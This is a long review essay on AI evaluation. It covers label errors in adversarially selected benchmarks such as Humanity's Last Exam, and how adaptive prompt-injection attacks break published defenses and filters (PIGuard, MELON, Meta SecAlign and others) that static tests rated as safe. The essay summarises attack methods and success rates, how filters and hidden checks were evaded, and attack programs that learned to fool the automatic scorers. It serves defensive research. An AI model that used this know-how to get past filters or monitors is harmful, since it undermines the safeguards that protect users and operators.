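*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), one of the best-known current AI benchmarks, used this kind of selection. It contains 2,500 very difficult academic questions from experts around the world. Before a question could go to human reviewers, the organizers tested it on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, plus two more OpenAI models if it had no image. All of the models had to answer incorrectly, except that one could be right on a multiple-choice question, since it might have guessed. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed this check.

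The models used to filter the questions scored below 10 percent when the benchmark came out. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that such low scores are "partially by design". The scores were above zero mainly because a model's answers vary between runs, so it sometimes correctly answers a question it failed during selection.

A question with a wrong official answer is almost certain to pass this check, because a model that solves it correctly counts as having failed. If 5 percent of the 70,000 attempts had wrong official answers, that would be 3,500 questions, or 27 percent of the 13,000 that went to the reviewers. The reviewers had to catch these errors, but according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, they spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answer in full. The article also reports that an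 audit by FutureHouse, which builds AI research agents, found wrong or misleading answers to about 29 percent of the biology and chemistry questions. Phan and colleagues put expert disagreement at 15.4 percent for the public questions and about 18 percent for a subset in health and related sciences.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, went through all 2,500 questions. They confirmed 668 as they stood and corrected 1,143. They could not settle the other 689, often because the question left out an assumption or needed a specialist they didn't have. Some corrections touched only the explanation that accompanies an answer, which has no effect on scores. The last two columns of this table cover only text questions where Zhai and colleagues changed the question or the answer:

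| Model | All text questions, original | All text questions, corrected | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
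| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

For most of the models, the gain on the whole test is about 26 percent of the gain on the changed questions, so the changed questions must make up about a quarter of the test. By that estimate, Claude Opus 4.6, for example, scored about 46 percent on the unchanged questions. It scored 20 percent on the changed questions before their errors were corrected and 50 percent after. The corrected questions were no harder than the others, so their apparent difficulty came from the errors.

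The corrections may make the models look somewhat better than they are. Zhai and colleagues used answers from leading models to find suspicious questions and propose repairs, although human experts made the final decisions. This method is good at finding errors that lower models' scores, but it is less likely to find a wrong official answer that the models also gave.

Scores have risen a lot since the launch. In August 2026 the top entry on Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard* was Claude Fable 5, with 55.5 percent on 2,158 text questions from the original version. That version has so many faulty questions that a model that got everything right would still score well below 100 percent, so 55.5 percent is closer to the highest achievable score than it looks. The low early scores were also easy to misread. Bowman calls reports that understate what AI systems can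 do "underclaiming", and lists results on adversarially built tests as one source of it.

Selecting questions against named models doesn't have to bring in so many errors. *KMMMU* (2026), a benchmark of Korean exam questions with images, started from 68,214 questions that people had already cleaned and checked. It ran them past four models in sequence (Phi-3.5-Vision, InternVL-3.5-38B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Gemini 2.5 Flash) and kept those that none of the four solved. It used the models only to find difficult questions and relied on the original exams' answer keys and human checks for the correct answers, so a question could not get in just because whoever wrote it had made a mistake. Any errors left after the checks would still be concentrated among the questions kept, but there should be far fewer of them to begin with.

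The answer keys do not correct the other bias. Two of the four filtering models belong to the Gemini 2.5 family. If the AFLite results apply to models of this kind, models closely related to those two will score lower on *KMMMU* than equally capable unrelated models.

### The case for selecting hard examples

Supporters of the practice can point out that an ordinary test stops being useful once every model scores 90 percent on it. Selecting examples that fool one model, the adversary, lowers scores, which restores some room for improvement. Phang and colleagues found that this happened for nearly all of their models, whichever one served as the adversary. They consider selection a workable way to build harder tests, as long as nobody uses the adversary to measure a test's difficulty.

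A test set that is harder for every model isn't necessarily better, though. Wrong labels also lower every model's score, as the faulty questions in Humanity's Last Exam did, so somebody has to inspect the examples to find out whether they are difficult or mistaken.

The evidence on rankings is more favorable. The seven models in the table above rank in the same order on the original and corrected tests, except that the corrections broke a tie between two of them. Errors in a quarter of the questions had lowered each model's score by 8 to 12 points. But these models are up to 20 points apart. On the changed questions alone, where the original scores were closer together, GPT-5.2 moved from third to first after the corrections.

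*Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) also found stable rankings. Its benchmark consists of questions meant to draw biased answers from chatbots, each scored for how well it does so. The researchers raised the minimum score for inclusion from 1.25 to 3 in steps of 0.25, and the models stayed in almost exactly the same order. This result supports stricter selection, but it doesn't show whether the order would hold if the questions had been selected against a different model. In the AFLite experiment, the rankings moved when the adversary changed.

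A test of this kind is most reliable for comparing models that differ widely in ability and are about equally related to the adversary. Humanity's Last Exam comes fairly close to this for the largest American companies, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each had at least one model in the filter. An attack corpus gathered against a single filter usually doesn't, because one filter in a comparison may be derived from the source filter while another is unrelated to it.

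Even a correct ranking doesn't measure the share of attacks an operator's own filter will miss, which is the figure the operator most needs. Bowman argues that the absolute score on such a test is meaningless, because even a competent person would score zero on a test made up only of their mistakes and debatable judgments. He still considers adversarial collection useful for analyzing how models behave and for comparing the robustness of a known set of models. For a new benchmark, he recommends a slow method in which researchers decide what the test should cover, hire careful people to write a representative sample, and check every example, and he says a small test is fine.

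## How much does reusing old attacks overstate robustness?

Reusing old attacks can overstate robustness by nearly 100 percentage points or hardly at all. In one test, a stored attack succeeded 1 percent of the time against a defended assistant, while attacks designed for that assistant succeeded 99 percent of the time. In other tests, the two rates were nearly the same. The gap depends on the defense, the model behind it and how hard the attackers try, so no standard correction can convert the success rate of stored attacks into that of attacks designed for the target.

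### How defenses for image classifiers kept failing

Researchers first ran into this problem with adversarial images, ordinary pictures changed slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner published attacks that bypassed ten methods of detecting such images. Nasr and colleagues recount that an attacker could fool the classifier and its detector at the same time. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke many defenses that had looked robust against fixed attacks. Developers began to run adaptive attacks on their own defenses, but in 2020 Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen that had already passed such tests, according to *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026).

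Some of these defenses had disabled the usual attack without making the classifier more robust. The usual attack changes the pixels step by step along the gradient. If the classifier is extremely confident, the computer may round the gradient to zero, which leaves the attack no direction to follow even when a small change to the image would fool the classifier. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, examined one such classifier that was 81 percent accurate on unaltered images and 80 percent accurate under one gradient attack. A similar attack that measured the error differently reduced its accuracy to 41 percent.

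Croce and Hein's remedy was AutoAttack, a package of four attacks that run with the same settings on every model. Three of them use gradients and one uses only the model's output scores. A picture counts as broken if any of the four succeeds. They ran the package on 49 models from recent papers and found that all but one were less robust than their developers had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight of those.

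Unlike an attack corpus, which reuses the same attacks, AutoAttack generates new images for each model. The results are still comparable because the procedure never changes. Croce and Hein offer it only as a minimum test, since it isn't redesigned for unusual defenses. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) built a public leaderboard on AutoAttack, where they flag unreliable results and invite outsiders to submit adaptive attacks. They also noticed that researchers kept testing new attack methods on the same two public models, and that some methods might have overfitted to them. An attack method, like a corpus, can therefore be biased toward the models it was developed on.

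### Twelve defenses, four kinds of attacker

Language models have no equivalent of AutoAttack, because words can't be changed by tiny amounts the way pixels can, and gradient methods for text are still unreliable. In their October 2025 study of 12 published defenses, Nasr and colleagues therefore used several attack methods, choosing the ones they expected to work best against each defense. The developers of most of these defenses had reported attack success rates near zero.

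All the methods work by repeated trial and revision, and they differ in what proposes the attacks:

- The gradient method calculates which changes of wording should help.
- In reinforcement learning, a language model writes attacks, and training adjusts its weights toward the ones that score well.
- The search method keeps a pool of past attacks and asks a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to improve on them. A second model grades each attempt, and the search stops after 800 tries.
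- More than 500 people took part in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes.

Two of the defenses change only the prompt: Spotlighting, which the email challenge also used, and prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an assistant carries out office tasks while reading planted instructions, static attacks had succeeded against these two defenses as little as 1 percent of the time. But the search succeeded at least 95 percent of the time on three of the four models tested. Reinforcement learning beat a third prompting defense, RPO, which is aimed at jailbreaks, 98 percent of the time.

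Three other defenses trained the model on known attacks. Reinforcement learning attacks succeeded every time against two of them, StruQ and Circuit Breakers. AgentDojo's static attacks had a reported success rate of 2 percent against the third, Meta SecAlign, and the search raised that to 96 percent.

Four of the defenses were filters. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the assistant, the search succeeded at least 90 percent of the time against Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, and 71 percent against PIGuard. The attacker could see each filter's confidence score, which customers of a real service usually can't see.

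The last two defenses rely on a hidden check. One of them, MELON, runs the assistant a second time without the user's request and raises an alarm if the assistant still tries to take the same actions. A strong general search that used no information about MELON succeeded 76 percent of the time on the model Llama 3.3 70B. When the attacker could use the published description of MELON, the rate rose by 19 percentage points, to 95 percent.

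As a group, people did even better than programs. At least one contestant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both had attempted, while the search succeeded in 69 percent. But this compares up to several hundred people with a single run of a program. Only three contestants attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75 percent, and the other two did worse than the search.

The choice of defenses also makes the overall result look bleaker. Nasr and colleagues left out systems such as CaMeL, which plan the assistant's actions before it reads any untrusted text, because attacks on them were bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. These systems suit fewer tasks, but the study gives no reason to think attacks would break them as they broke the 12 defenses it tested.

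### How much of the gap comes from the defense?

Nasr and colleagues also ran one of AgentDojo's standard attack templates on the same defenses, and ran both kinds of attack with no defense at all. These are the results for two of the four models:

| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
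| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |

In the first row, with no defense in place, the search beat the template by 70 points on Gemini. With Spotlighting the gap was 71 points, so almost none of it comes from what the attacker learned about Spotlighting. The template is a weak attack and gets one try per scenario, while the search counts as successful if any of up to 800 tries works.

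For PIGuard and MELON, the static test greatly exaggerated how much the defense helps. Both completely blocked the template on Gemini, but against the search, PIGuard lowered the attack success rate only from 100 to 71 percent, and MELON only to 89 percent. PIGuard also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed from 74 to 39 percent.

The template never worked on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defense, so the static test could not show whether any of these defenses helped. Ma and colleagues found almost the same with Claude Haiku 4.5, where their static attack succeeded 0.3 percent of the time on the undefended model. A developer who puts any filter in front of such a model can truthfully report an attack success rate close to zero.

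More recent models are still weaker against adaptive attacks than static ones. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found a wide gap for both models. Fable 5 appeared to resist one adaptive search, but the study attributes much of this resistance to the model declining to engage, which doesn't show that it can answer safely.

### Why a second study found a smaller gap

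A June 2026 study by He and colleagues tested seven defenses, most of which Nasr and colleagues had also tested, and found a smaller gap than they had. It ran five static and six adaptive attacks on each defense and compared the most successful of each kind. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the average attack success rate across the seven defenses was 21.7 percent for static attacks and 41.8 percent for adaptive ones. The three defenses that had looked best against static attacks did much worse against adaptive ones. The rate rose from 5.7 to 50 percent for PIGuard, from 6 to 30 for MELON, and from 4.5 to 25 for Meta SecAlign. It hardly changed for prompt sandwiching, from 25.5 to 27.5 percent.

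The adaptive figures are lower partly because the attackers were weaker. He and colleagues used the search method of Nasr and colleagues, but with a four-billion-parameter model proposing the attacks instead of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and with at most 200 tries instead of 800. The attacking model was given the assistant's replies and actions but not the filters' scores. The assistant was also a different and much smaller model. Their version of Meta SecAlign is presumably Qwen3-4B trained in the same way, while Nasr and colleagues attacked the 70-billion-parameter model that Meta released.

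The choice of test cases, by contrast, exaggerates the gap between static and adaptive attacks. The static attacks ran on 420 cases, but the adaptive ones ran on only 40 because running them on all 420 would have cost too much. He and colleagues picked cases in which at least one of six simple templates had already worked on the undefended model, so the adaptive results come from cases that favor the attacker. Those results are also imprecise, since a rate of 50 percent on 40 cases has a standard error of about 8 percentage points.

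Because of this selection, at least one of the six simple templates had worked in each of the 40 cases, yet the best adaptive attack on the undefended model succeeded in only 57.5 percent of them. An attacker who tried all six templates in turn would have done better. An adaptive attack isn't necessarily a strong one, so these figures probably still overstate the defenses' robustness.

Ma and colleagues used a third kind of attacker, which learned only how often each attempt had succeeded and had six rounds to improve it. PIGuard appears in all three studies:

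| Study | Assistant's model | Static ASR with PIGuard | Adaptive ASR with PIGuard | Adaptive ASR with no defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 71% | 100% |
| Nasr and colleagues | GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 49% | 75% |
| He and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 5.7% | 50% | 57.5% |
| Ma and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 28% | 52.4% |

On a fifth model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Ma and colleagues measured an adaptive attack success rate of only 4.6 percent. The static success rates are all close to zero, while the adaptive ones range from 4.6 to 71 percent, so PIGuard's static result is almost no help in predicting how often a determined attacker would succeed.

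The last column also changes how the studies compare. PIGuard lowered the attack success rate by 29 percentage points on Gemini 2.5 Pro but by only 7.5 points on Qwen3-4B, even though the remaining rate was higher on Gemini (71 percent, compared with 50 percent on Qwen3-4B).

The mix of tasks also matters. Ma and colleagues sorted users' requests by how much they left open. When the user named the action and all its details, 17 percent of attacks got past PIGuard and succeeded on GPT-4o-mini. When the user told the assistant to do whatever a document said, the rate was 54 percent, because a planted instruction can then look like ordinary content.

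### Meta SecAlign under three kinds of attack

The 70-billion-parameter Meta SecAlign is one of the few defenses that researchers have tested with templates, with replayed human attacks and with adaptive attacks:

| Attack | ASR | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo's templates | 2% | Test cases in which the fixed attack worked |
| Replayed emails from LLMail-Inject | 32% | Stored emails that triggered an unauthorized action |
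| Search aimed at the defended model | 96% | Scenarios in which any of up to 800 tries worked |

The first figure comes from the developers, but Nasr and colleagues got 5 percent when they ran a template themselves. The second comes from Abdelnabi and colleagues' replay of the contest emails.

The table illustrates how much the choice of attack and scoring can matter, but the differences between its rows don't measure how much each step toward a real attacker adds, because the tests use different tasks and scoring. The emails target an email assistant, while the other two tests use AgentDojo's office tasks. The 32 percent is an average over many thousands of emails, most of which failed, while the 96 percent gives the attacker credit for the best of hundreds of tries. If Abdelnabi and colleagues had counted scenarios in which any stored email worked, the replay would probably have scored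 close to 100 percent as well.

### What a failed replay proves

A stored attack that succeeds proves that the defense has a weakness, but one that fails proves little. To make this exact, take $n$ scenarios and let $b_i(a)$ be 1 if attack $a$ works in scenario $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. Let $S$ be the stored attacks and $A$ all the attacks that somebody could send, including the stored ones. Then

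$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{a\in S}b_i(a)\;\le\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{a\in A}b_i(a)$$

The left side is the share of scenarios that the stored attacks can break, and the right side is the share that some attack can break. Adding attacks to $S$ can raise the left side, but never above the right. A replay therefore gives a lower bound on the worst-case success rate, but no upper bound below 100 percent.

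Croce and Hein found a case where reused attacks were enough to disprove the reported robustness. They made adversarial images for one version of a classifier and reused them on two other versions that had a random component. The developers had reported that these two versions kept 42 and 48 percent accuracy under attack, but the reused images reduced their accuracy to 8 and 10 percent.

Nasr and colleagues found that their programs sometimes learned to fool the automatic scoring instead of the defense, so they checked by hand that the attacks scored as successful had actually beaten the defense.

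How much should a good static result raise one's confidence? That depends on how often weak defenses get good static results too. Suppose half of all new defenses are truly robust, that robust ones always pass the static test, and that a share $w$ of the weak ones also pass. The chance that a defense which passed is robust is then

$$\frac{0.5}{0.5+0.5\,w}=\frac{1}{1+w}$$

This would be 91 percent if only a tenth of weak defenses passed, but 56 percent if 80 percent did, barely above the starting 50 percent. The GPT-5 Mini results suggest that $w$ can be close to 1, since even the undefended model passed.

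The same logic applies to failed adaptive attacks, though a strong one makes $w$ smaller. JBShield, for example, is a jailbreak filter that uses a model's internal activations. Its developers tested it against attacks adjusted to evade it and reported a 0 percent ASR in some settings. Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, then tried several designs of their own, and the one that worked averaged 46 percent. JBShield raises an alarm only if two scores are both high, so an attack has to lower just one of them. The developers had designed their adjusted attack to lower one score and raise the other.

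Nasr and colleagues conclude that even a serious evaluation can at best "fail to prove that the defense is broken." A reason to expect attacks to fail is better evidence of robustness than a list of attacks that failed. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a program that revised its attacks over hundreds of rounds. The program broke every defense that relied on the model to protect itself, but ordinary code that checked the model's answers for secrets let none through in 15,000 attacks.

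If those attacks had been independent draws from one source, zero successes would put that source's success rate below about 0.02 percent, with 95 percent confidence. This bound applies only to that one attacking program. The design of the check is more reassuring than the count. The check is ordinary code, so wording that persuades a model has no effect on it, though it might still miss a secret that the model had disguised.

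### The case for static tests

Static tests take little compute. Running one template on the 420 cases that He and colleagues used takes 420 runs of the assistant. Searching for an attack in each case, with up to 200 tries, could take 84,000 runs for one defense and one search method. A contest takes even more resources, and nobody can repeat it exactly because the contestants will have learned from the first round.

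Static results are also easier to compare. Nasr and colleagues warn that their figures are not necessarily comparable across defenses, because their benchmarks and attacks differed between defenses. A fixed set of attacks tests every defense the same way, except that it is biased against the filter people wrote the attacks to beat.

The best argument for static tests is that many real attackers copy what worked elsewhere instead of designing their own attacks. Contestants in the capture-the-flag competition did this when they sent the same opening message to many defenses. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters can be useful against unsophisticated or opportunistic attackers, even though determined ones get through.

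The value of a filter then depends on how common the copiers are. Suppose 90 percent of the attackers of a Gemini 2.5 Pro assistant use the old template, and 10 percent search as hard as the program did. The expected success rate is 0.9 times the static figure plus 0.1 times the adaptive one:

| Defense | If 90% of attackers copy | If all attackers search |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | 35% | 99% |
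| PIGuard | 7% | 71% |

With this mix of attackers, PIGuard stops about four-fifths of the attacks that would have succeeded, and the static test correctly ranked it above Spotlighting. The numbers are rough, because the static test allows one try and the adaptive test allows hundreds. The 90 percent figure is invented, and none of these studies measured the real share. That share would also change, because once someone finds and posts an attack that beats PIGuard, the copiers will use it.

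A static test is therefore enough to reject a defense that fails it, and to check that an update has not reintroduced an old vulnerability. It also supports a claim about attacks already in circulation, if the developer compares the result with the undefended model's. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) makes this kind of limited claim for a new training method, which lowered the success rate of attacks on a Gemma model in AgentDojo from 39.5 to 1 percent. The paper states that it considers only attacks chosen independently of the defended model, and it doesn't count a failed attempt to optimize an attack as evidence that the model would withstand adaptive attackers.

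## Does training on attacks against one filter help another?

Training on attacks against one filter usually helps another filter somewhat. How much it helps depends on which attacks the corpus keeps and what other data the developer adds.

A developer can retrain a filter on the attacks that beat it, and other developers can train different filters on the same attacks. A developer can also have a program generate new attacks while a filter trains, so that the attacks adapt as the filter changes. The most careful comparisons of stored attacks date from 2017 to 2021 and used models that answered questions about a text or labeled images. These models are tiny by current standards, so the results are more useful for understanding how such training works than for predicting how much it would improve a filter today.

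### A randomized experiment with question writers

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, showed crowdworkers short Wikipedia passages and asked for five questions about each. They randomly assigned each worker to one of three groups. The first group earned a bonus for each question that the model BERT got wrong, and the second for each question that another model, ELECTRA, got wrong. The third group wrote questions without any model. Each group wrote about 50,000 questions on the same passages.

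The researchers built two training sets from the BERT group's questions. One contained only questions that had fooled BERT, much like the evading subset of an attack corpus. The other was a random sample of the group's questions about the same passages, whether or not they had fooled BERT. A third set contained ordinary questions from the group that worked without a model. All three had the same number of questions per passage, about 11,300 in total.

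The table gives the results for RoBERTa, which serves as the target defender because none of the writers had faced it. Each figure is the average percentage of exactly correct answers, calculated from the published scores. "Adversarial" covers three test sets that other people wrote to fool models, and "outside" covers 12 datasets from a range of sources. In the last two columns, RoBERTa also trained on 23,100 existing questions.

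| Questions used for training | Alone: adversarial | Alone: outside | With existing questions: adversarial | With existing questions: outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooled BERT | 32.8 | 38.0 | 36.9 | 42.2 |
| Written to fool BERT, random sample | 33.5 | 42.6 | 37.0 | 47.0 |
| Written without a model | 24.3 | 43.9 | 28.7 | 47.7 |

Questions written to fool BERT made RoBERTa much better on the adversarial tests and worse on the outside ones. (One of the 12 outside datasets was itself written against a model, and there the adversarial questions helped.)

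Most of the harm came from keeping only the questions that had fooled BERT. Trained on the existing questions alone, RoBERTa scored 26.7 on the adversarial tests and 46.6 on the outside ones. Adding the questions that fooled BERT raised the adversarial score by 10 points and lowered the outside score by 4. Adding the random sample raised the adversarial score just as much without lowering the outside score. A developer who trains a filter on an attack corpus would therefore do well to include the failed attempts.

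BERT itself gained less from the questions that had fooled it. It averaged 16.9 on the adversarial tests after training on them alone, compared with 17.7 after training on ordinary questions. This small difference means little because BERT's scores varied a lot between training runs. It also did about 10 points worse on the outside tests. When the existing questions were added to the training data, the questions that had fooled BERT gave it an advantage on the adversarial tests, 22.7 to 19.1.

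The types of questions help explain the harm. In the ordinary validation set, 148 questions began with "when", compared with 103 in the random sample of the BERT group's work and 50 in the set that fooled BERT. BERT was probably good at dates, so writers asked about them less, and keeping only the questions that fooled BERT then removed many of the date questions they did write. Similarly, if filter A catches every attack hidden in encoded text, attackers could stop encoding their messages, and a filter B trained only on the attacks that evaded A may never learn to catch encoded ones.

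### Data from a weaker model

Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020), in *Beat the AI*, had earlier created AdversarialQA, with separate parts written against BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa (from weakest to strongest). They kept only questions that the model in use had failed to answer. They then trained each model on 10,000 questions from each collection, and on 10,000 ordinary questions about the same passages for comparison. Scores are out of 100 and give partial credit when an answer shares words with the correct one:

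| Model | Trained on questions that beat | Ordinary questions | Questions that beat BiDAF | Questions that beat BERT | Questions that beat RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | None (ordinary) | 54.3 | 15.7 | 13.5 | 13.5 |
| BiDAF | BiDAF | 20.9 | 11.6 | 14.8 | 13.5 |
| BiDAF | BERT | 19.8 | 14.4 | 14.5 | 15.0 |
| BiDAF | RoBERTa | 20.2 | 13.5 | 17.0 | 16.0 |
| BERT | None (ordinary) | 82.7 | 49.3 | 27.3 | 23.0 |
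| BERT | BiDAF | 80.6 | 61.1 | 48.8 | 42.5 |
| BERT | BERT | 75.7 | 57.5 | 47.9 | 40.0 |
| BERT | RoBERTa | 71.7 | 52.0 | 45.9 | 41.2 |
| RoBERTa | None (ordinary) | 82.8 | 53.8 | 34.0 | 22.1 |
| RoBERTa | BiDAF | 80.0 | 64.3 | 51.5 | 39.9 |
| RoBERTa | BERT | 75.1 | 60.7 | 49.8 | 38.8 |
| RoBERTa | RoBERTa | 72.1 | 57.1 | 49.5 | 41.0 |

Training on questions that had beaten a weak model helped a stronger one a great deal. On the questions that had beaten RoBERTa, training on questions that had beaten BiDAF raised RoBERTa's score from 22.1 to 39.9, while training on RoBERTa's own failures raised it to 41.0. For BERT, the BiDAF questions helped slightly more than BERT's own failures.

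The results changed a little when each model also trained on the full set of about 88,000 ordinary questions. Without any adversarial training data, RoBERTa then scored 26.7 on the questions that had beaten it. Adding the BiDAF questions raised its score to 42.4, and adding its own failures instead raised it to 45.9. Questions gathered against BiDAF, a weaker model, therefore provided about four-fifths of the gain from training on RoBERTa's own failures. Including the ordinary questions also prevented the side effect in the table, where training on questions that had beaten stronger models made BERT and RoBERTa worse at ordinary ones.

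Patching still left most of the weakness, since people scored 73.7 on the questions that had beaten RoBERTa. Some of a model's failures are also due to chance in a single training run. When Bartolo and colleagues retrained RoBERTa on the same data with different random settings, it scored 26.7 on questions where the original had scored 5.9. A developer who patches a filter should compare it with a copy retrained without the new attacks, because some of the apparent improvement may come from retraining alone.

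BiDAF, the oldest and weakest model, learned almost nothing from the hard questions and got much worse at ordinary ones. A filter has to be capable enough to learn from difficult attacks, so operators who choose a very small filter to save computing time may find that this training doesn't help.

### Twenty rounds of collection

Kaushik and colleagues collected their data in a single round against fixed models. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) tested whether the drawbacks would disappear if collection went on for much longer. Crowdworkers read one of ten paragraphs and wrote sentences that either followed from it or did not. One group worked without a model, another tried to fool a fixed copy of RoBERTa, and the third tried to fool a copy that the researchers retrained after every round. Each group wrote 550 sentences a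 round for 20 rounds.

For the test, researchers wrote about 1,000 sentences on the same ten paragraphs without using a model. For the first four rounds, ordinary data produced the most accurate RoBERTa. By round 20, data collected against the retrained model did best, with 84.4 percent accuracy and 26 percent fewer errors than ordinary data. Data collected against the fixed model came in between.

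Wallace and colleagues then trained a different model, ALBERT, on each of the three collections. Its accuracy was 83.1 percent with ordinary data, 84.6 percent with data collected against the fixed RoBERTa, and 85.8 percent with data collected against the retrained one. ALBERT made 16 percent fewer errors with the last collection than with ordinary data, compared with 26 percent fewer for RoBERTa. More than half of the benefit therefore carried over to ALBERT, and the rest was specific to RoBERTa.

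These results mostly agree with the earlier trial. In both studies, ordinary data worked better when the collection effort was short. Wallace and colleagues also kept every sentence whose label other workers had confirmed, including those that failed to fool the model, which avoided the selection that caused most of the harm in the trial. Their test used the same paragraphs as the training data, while the trial's outside tests used other material. On two outside tests, their adversarial data did no better or worse than ordinary data. So a long effort can make a model much better at the kind of input people attacked, but there is little sign that it helps elsewhere.

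Adversarial sentences cost about twice as much as ordinary ones because they took longer to write and check. The researchers still considered a smaller adversarial collection better value in the long run than an ordinary one bought for the same money.

### How a model can learn to hide its gradients

The case for borrowing attacks from other models is older still. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, studied image classifiers that train on attacks against themselves. Ideally, such training minimizes the loss on the worst small change to each image:

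$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta;x',y)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is an image with label $y$, and the attacker may change each pixel by at most $\varepsilon$. Finding the worst change takes many steps, so developers of large classifiers approximated it with one:

$$x'=x+\varepsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta;x,y)\big)$$

This attack measures the slope of the loss at the original image and moves every pixel in the direction that seems to raise the loss most. Training can lower the classifier's loss by making it robust, so that no small change fools it. Training can also lower the loss equally well by making the loss surface curve sharply around each image, so that the slope there points in a useless direction. The attack then produces harmless images, but the classifier is still easy to fool.

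After the classifier Inception v3 was trained on one-step attacks against itself, its error rate under such an attack was 26.6 percent, compared with 69.6 percent for the ordinary version. The trained version's error rate was 64.8 percent when the attacker took a small random step away from the original image before measuring the slope. Images made to fool a different, undefended classifier produced an error rate of 36.3 percent, also higher than under the original one-step attack.

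Tramèr and colleagues' remedy was to take some of the training attacks from other classifiers that no longer changed. The model in training can't weaken these attacks by bending its own loss surface, because nobody uses its gradients to make them. The attacks can even be prepared in advance, like a stored corpus. These are the error rates, where the last column gives the worst result over attacks made on classifiers that played no part in training:

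| Classifier | Training attacks | No attack | One-step attack on itself | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | None | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3 | On itself | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3 | On itself and two others | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | None | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | On itself | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
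| Inception ResNet v2 | On itself and two others | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

Training on attacks against other models made the classifiers clearly more robust to attacks transferred from elsewhere, but slightly less accurate on ordinary inputs. It did not help against stronger attacks by someone with full access to the classifier. Under the random-step attack and attacks with several steps, error rates were about as high as for the classifiers trained only on attacks against themselves.

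Such training may also leave different defenses with the same weaknesses. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that adversarially trained image classifiers blocked attacks built against ordinary classifiers fairly well, but were vulnerable to attacks built against one another. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) attributes such transfer to classifiers becoming sensitive to the same parts of the input, even when their architectures differ. Training many companies' filters on the same public attack datasets could have a similar effect.

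### Stored attacks and today's AI defenses

Some AI companies already have data on attacks against models other than their own. To support robustness research, the organizers of the competition in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* give each participating lab the complete attack data on its own models and on the open-weight ones. They don't report how much the data improved the labs' defenses.

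To measure that gain, a developer would train one copy of filter B on red-team attacks against filter A, and another on equally many attacks against B. New attackers would then try to beat both copies, with both set to the same false-positive rate. None of the recent studies discussed here does this, so the evidence about today's guard models is indirect.

*Defense-as-Skill* (2026) tuned a guard on attacks against one model, GLM-5, and then placed it unchanged in front of other models. The guard still worked, although safety and usefulness depended on the model it was protecting. This is encouraging for an operator who replaces a chatbot and keeps its filter.

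A developer can also use one filter to find another's gaps. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a system that retrains a guard on gaps that a separate classifier finds. If both the guard and the classifier miss an attack, it never enters the training data.

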